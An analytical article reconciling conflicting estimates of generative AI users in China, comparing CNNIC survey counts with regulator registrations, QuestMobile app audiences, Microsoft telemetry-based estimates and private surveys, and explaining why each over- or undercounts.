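CGTN's *China's generative AI service users surpass 600 million*, a story from China's state broadcaster, reports the internet regulator's total of more than 600 million registered users at the end of 2024. CNNIC's survey for the same month found 249 million people using generative AI, which works out to about 2.4 accounts per person. By then 302 services had completed the regulator's registration process, and anyone who tried several chatbots could easily have opened several accounts.

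The total number of registrations is harder to reconcile with the survey. 王 and colleagues cite a news agency's figure, which they call incomplete, of more than 3.1 billion personal registrations for large-model applications by July 2025. That is six registrations for each of CNNIC's 515 million users, or more than two for every resident of China.

In CNNIC's own survey, the shares of generative AI users who had used Doubao, DeepSeek, Yuanbao, Kimi and Ernie Bot in the past six months add up to 179%, so the average user had used about 1.8 of the five. Counting each person once for each of these products they had used gives a total of 923 million, less than a third of the registrations. Smaller services, duplicate or abandoned accounts, and users abroad would have to make up the rest.

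Registrations are also a poor guide to growth. They rose by about 2.5 billion between the two dates, or more than nine for each user CNNIC added in the first half of 2025. Some of the increase may come from a wider definition, because the regulator's total covers generative AI services and the later one covers large-model applications. Registration totals are also cumulative, so they don't fall when people stop using a service.

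The same problem affects developer accounts. 王 and colleagues cite 159 million users of APIs, which let other software send requests to a model. Yet ModelScope, which an official at the regulator called China's largest repository of AI models, serves 16 million developers worldwide, according to CGTN.

### Monthly app audiences

QuestMobile, the measurement firm whose app data CNNIC also uses, put the monthly audience of AI apps at 680 million in June 2025 and 729 million that September, according to the news site Parameter. The June figure is 165 million higher than CNNIC's count. It should be lower, because it covers one month of use and CNNIC's count covers six months.

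The likely reason is that QuestMobile's total includes AI features inside other apps. Parameter reports that AI features in apps such as Baidu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, attract far more people than stand-alone AI apps. The total could therefore include people who only read AI-generated search answers. It might also count a person with two phones twice. The total is probably too high as an estimate of how many people knowingly use generative AI.

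QuestMobile's figure for stand-alone AI apps is much lower than CNNIC's counts. It was 499 million monthly users in May 2026, up 85.4% in a year (TechNode, 2026), which implies about 269 million in May 2025. The figure leaves out plug-ins and the AI features that phone makers build into their phones.

A monthly count also leaves out people who try a chatbot but don't come back every month, and there seem to be many of them. CNNIC's survey implies that 372 million people had used Doubao in the six months to June 2025, but QuestMobile put Doubao's monthly audience at 172 million that September. In the 2024 survey of minors that 王 and colleagues reproduce, 10.4% of young internet users said they had tried generative AI out of curiosity, with no particular purpose. They made up a large share of those who had used it.

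These app figures all date from after the jump in early 2025, so they cannot confirm that the number of users doubled, but they support the slowdown that followed. The total audience grew by 7% between June and September 2025, or about 15% per half-year, which is close to the 17% growth in CNNIC's count between June and December.

Despite that growth, most AI-native apps, meaning those built around AI from the start, were losing users, according to DIGITIMES's *China's AI app users hit 700 million*. Parameter puts the share at nearly 60% for the third quarter. The total could still rise if people were moving to a few large apps or using more AI inside apps they already had.

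In the year to mid-2026, the monthly audience of stand-alone apps grew by 85% and CNNIC's count by about 36%, so the audience rose from about half of CNNIC's count to about 70% of it. Many people who had only tried a chatbot in 2025 were probably using one regularly a year later. By May 2026 the average user opened these apps 92.7 times a month, or about three times a day, and spent 183 minutes a month in them.

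### Microsoft's estimates from Windows computers

Microsoft's estimates are far below CNNIC's. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the share of people in China aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI at 15.4% in the first half of 2025, 16.3% in the second half and 16.4% in the first quarter of 2026. CNNIC's rates were 36.5% in June 2025 and 42.8% in December 2025, even though CNNIC's denominator includes young children and old people.

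The estimates start from telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send to Microsoft unless the user opts out. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe the method. They look for visits to 19 listed AI products and exclude anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, because such light users would pull the AI share down. They then calculate

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor).

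The second term comes from the number of active Windows devices and Windows' share of the market. For the third, the researchers use each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, or the regional average if the country's ratio is more than 1.8 times that average. They also subtract an estimate of the people who use AI on both kinds of device. They assume that desktop and phone use are unrelated, so if 10% used AI on a desktop and 10% on a phone, the combined share would be 19%.

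Microsoft infers generative AI use on phones from general web traffic instead of observing it, a method that suits China badly. In CNNIC's December 2025 survey, 86.0% of generative AI users had used a stand-alone app, and many of them must have done so on a phone.

The data from Chinese computers are also thin, as Misra and colleagues acknowledge. When unusually few people in a country share their data, they mix in the global average. A country with half the average opt-in rate would get half of its initial AI share from that average. They do not give China's opt-in rate, so readers cannot tell how much of the Chinese estimate reflects Chinese behaviour. China's shares for the two halves of 2025, 15.4% and 16.3%, were almost the same as the world's 15.1% and 16.3%. The match could be a coincidence, since the mixing comes before the adjustments for devices.

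Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) says that its estimates are more uncertain for parts of China, and that they cover only selected websites and apps, not AI features built into other software.

The list of products is a bigger problem. It includes DeepSeek, Ernie Bot and Tongyi Qianwen but not Yuanbao, Kimi or Doubao, which was the most used product in CNNIC's June 2025 survey. The formula adjusts for devices that Microsoft cannot observe, but not for missing products.

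This probably explains an odd result in EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world*, which cites Microsoft's estimate that DeepSeek had 89% of the Chinese market at the end of 2025. CNNIC and QuestMobile, however, both found that more people used Doubao. The 89% is believable only as a share of the products that Microsoft tracks.

Missing products can't account for the whole gap. CNNIC's figures imply that 319 million people had used DeepSeek by June 2025, and DeepSeek is on Microsoft's list. The highest estimate from Misra and colleagues for all listed products combined is about 195 million. The difference in age range doesn't close the gap either, because CNNIC's profile implies about 320 million users between 20 and 59. Some of the remaining difference may arise because the researchers use monthly data, which cover a shorter period. The rest must come from errors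 in scaling up from Windows computers, from people overstating their use to CNNIC's interviewers, or from both.

Telemetry is more useful for timing, because it can date the start of the rise more precisely than a half-yearly survey can. Misra and colleagues found that China's AI user share, averaged over three months at a time, rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. CNNIC's count roughly doubled over the same half-year. The two methods have almost nothing in common, so their agreement is good evidence that the jump was real. Its size is less certain, because a person who switched from Doubao to DeepSeek would look like a new AI user in the telemetry, which would exaggerate both the rise and DeepSeek's part in it.

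The same researchers' other figure for China, 15.4%, is lower than the 20% because it pools data going back to late 2024, before the jump. The estimate of 195 million users describes the period after R1 came out, when CNNIC counted 515 million. AI News wrongly dates the estimate to June 2024, when CNNIC counted 230 million, which makes the two sources appear to roughly agree.

International comparisons are especially risky. Microsoft's table for early 2026 has China behind India, Mongolia and Peru, but CNNIC's rate for June 2026, which Xinhua reported as over 50%, would put China near the top of the same table. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports that only the United Arab Emirates and Singapore were clearly above 50% in Microsoft's next update, and that the United States was at 33.0%. Any gap between CNNIC's rate for China and Microsoft's rate for the United States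 would mostly reflect the difference between interviewing people and scaling up computer logs.

### Surveys of online adults, employees and young people

Other surveys find higher rates than CNNIC's, but among narrower groups. In a survey of online adults, S&P Global (2026) found that 89% of respondents in China used generative AI. Based on CNNIC's age breakdown, China has roughly 930 million internet users aged 20 or over, so 89% of them would be about 830 million people. CNNIC's count for June 2026 was a little over 700 million generative AI users of all ages.

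The sample probably explains much of this. Online panels tend to over-represent educated people in cities, and CNNIC's 2024 surveys found much higher use among the college-educated. People who answer online surveys are probably also more comfortable with new software than those CNNIC reaches by dialling random numbers. The 89% is close to the figure of about 88% that CNNIC's December 2025 data imply for internet users in their twenties, but it is a poor guide to the country as a whole.

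S&P Global's survey does agree with CNNIC's on the leading products. Its Chinese respondents were most likely to use Doubao and DeepSeek, which also led CNNIC's results a year earlier. This is another reason to doubt a measure that leaves out Doubao.

Employees also have high rates of AI use. The consulting firm BCG found that 88% of employees in China used AI in 2026, up from 87% in 2025, as reported in 钛媒体's *波士顿咨询报告：中国是亚太地区AI应用最广泛的市场之一*. The figure covers all AI, not only generative AI, and the survey leaves out schoolchildren and retired people. Because so few employees were left who didn't use AI, the one-point rise is weak evidence about growth in other groups. It is compatible with CNNIC's finding that use was spreading among older people.

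CNNIC's figures imply that 93% of internet users aged 19 or under used generative AI in June 2025. Sixth Tone's *China's Gen Z Embraces AI* reports that an even higher share of young respondents, 95%, use AI for work or study. That does not make CNNIC's implied rate more believable, because CNNIC's group includes children as young as six.

### A state body's figures

Fortune (2026) describes CNNIC as "government-controlled", and a state body might prefer high numbers because the government promotes AI use. However, CNNIC's total is lower than the regulator's account totals and QuestMobile's full audience, and its rate is well below those from private surveys. CNNIC also reported that the number of users rose by only about 8% in the second half of 2024, which is modest if it was trying to show rapid growth. None of this rules out pressure on the figures, but there is better evidence for ordinary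 survey error.

Misra and colleagues list reliance on self-reported surveys among the limitations of earlier research. The same limitation applies to CNNIC, which cannot check whether respondents really used a chatbot. But Misra and colleagues present telemetry as a complement to surveys, and their own method cannot detect people who use only Doubao.

### Agreement on timing, disagreement on level

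The table sets CNNIC's count for June 2025 beside the nearest figures from other sources.

| Source | What the figure counts | Period | Result | Likely error as a count of people using generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 王 and colleagues | Personal registrations | Total to July 2025 | 3.1 billion | Far too high |
| Parameter, from QuestMobile | Users of AI apps, including features in other apps | June 2025 | 680 million | Too high |
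| CNNIC | People who said they had used generative AI | Six months to June 2025 | 515 million | Unclear |
| TechNode, from QuestMobile (calculated) | Users of stand-alone AI apps | May 2025 | 269 million | Too low |
| Misra and colleagues | Working-age users of 19 products | After January 2025, three-month average | 195 million | Too low |

The two QuestMobile figures give the most useful range, and CNNIC's count is near the middle of it. The range is too wide to show whether the true number was closer to 400 million or 600 million. A total as low as Microsoft's is unlikely, since 269 million people were already using stand-alone apps in a single month.

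CNNIC and Microsoft agree that use rose sharply in early 2025, and CNNIC and QuestMobile agree that growth slowed later that year. CNNIC and Microsoft differ on 2026. Microsoft estimated that China's rate of use rose by only 0.1 percentage points in the first quarter, the smallest gain of any economy in its table, while the world rate rose by 1.5 points. CNNIC's count rose by roughly 100 million people in the first half of the year.

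QuestMobile's data support CNNIC's figure over Microsoft's. TechNode reports that, by QuestMobile's count, Doubao had 382 million monthly users by May 2026 and DeepSeek had 130 million. If most of the new users chose Doubao, Microsoft's method would have missed them.
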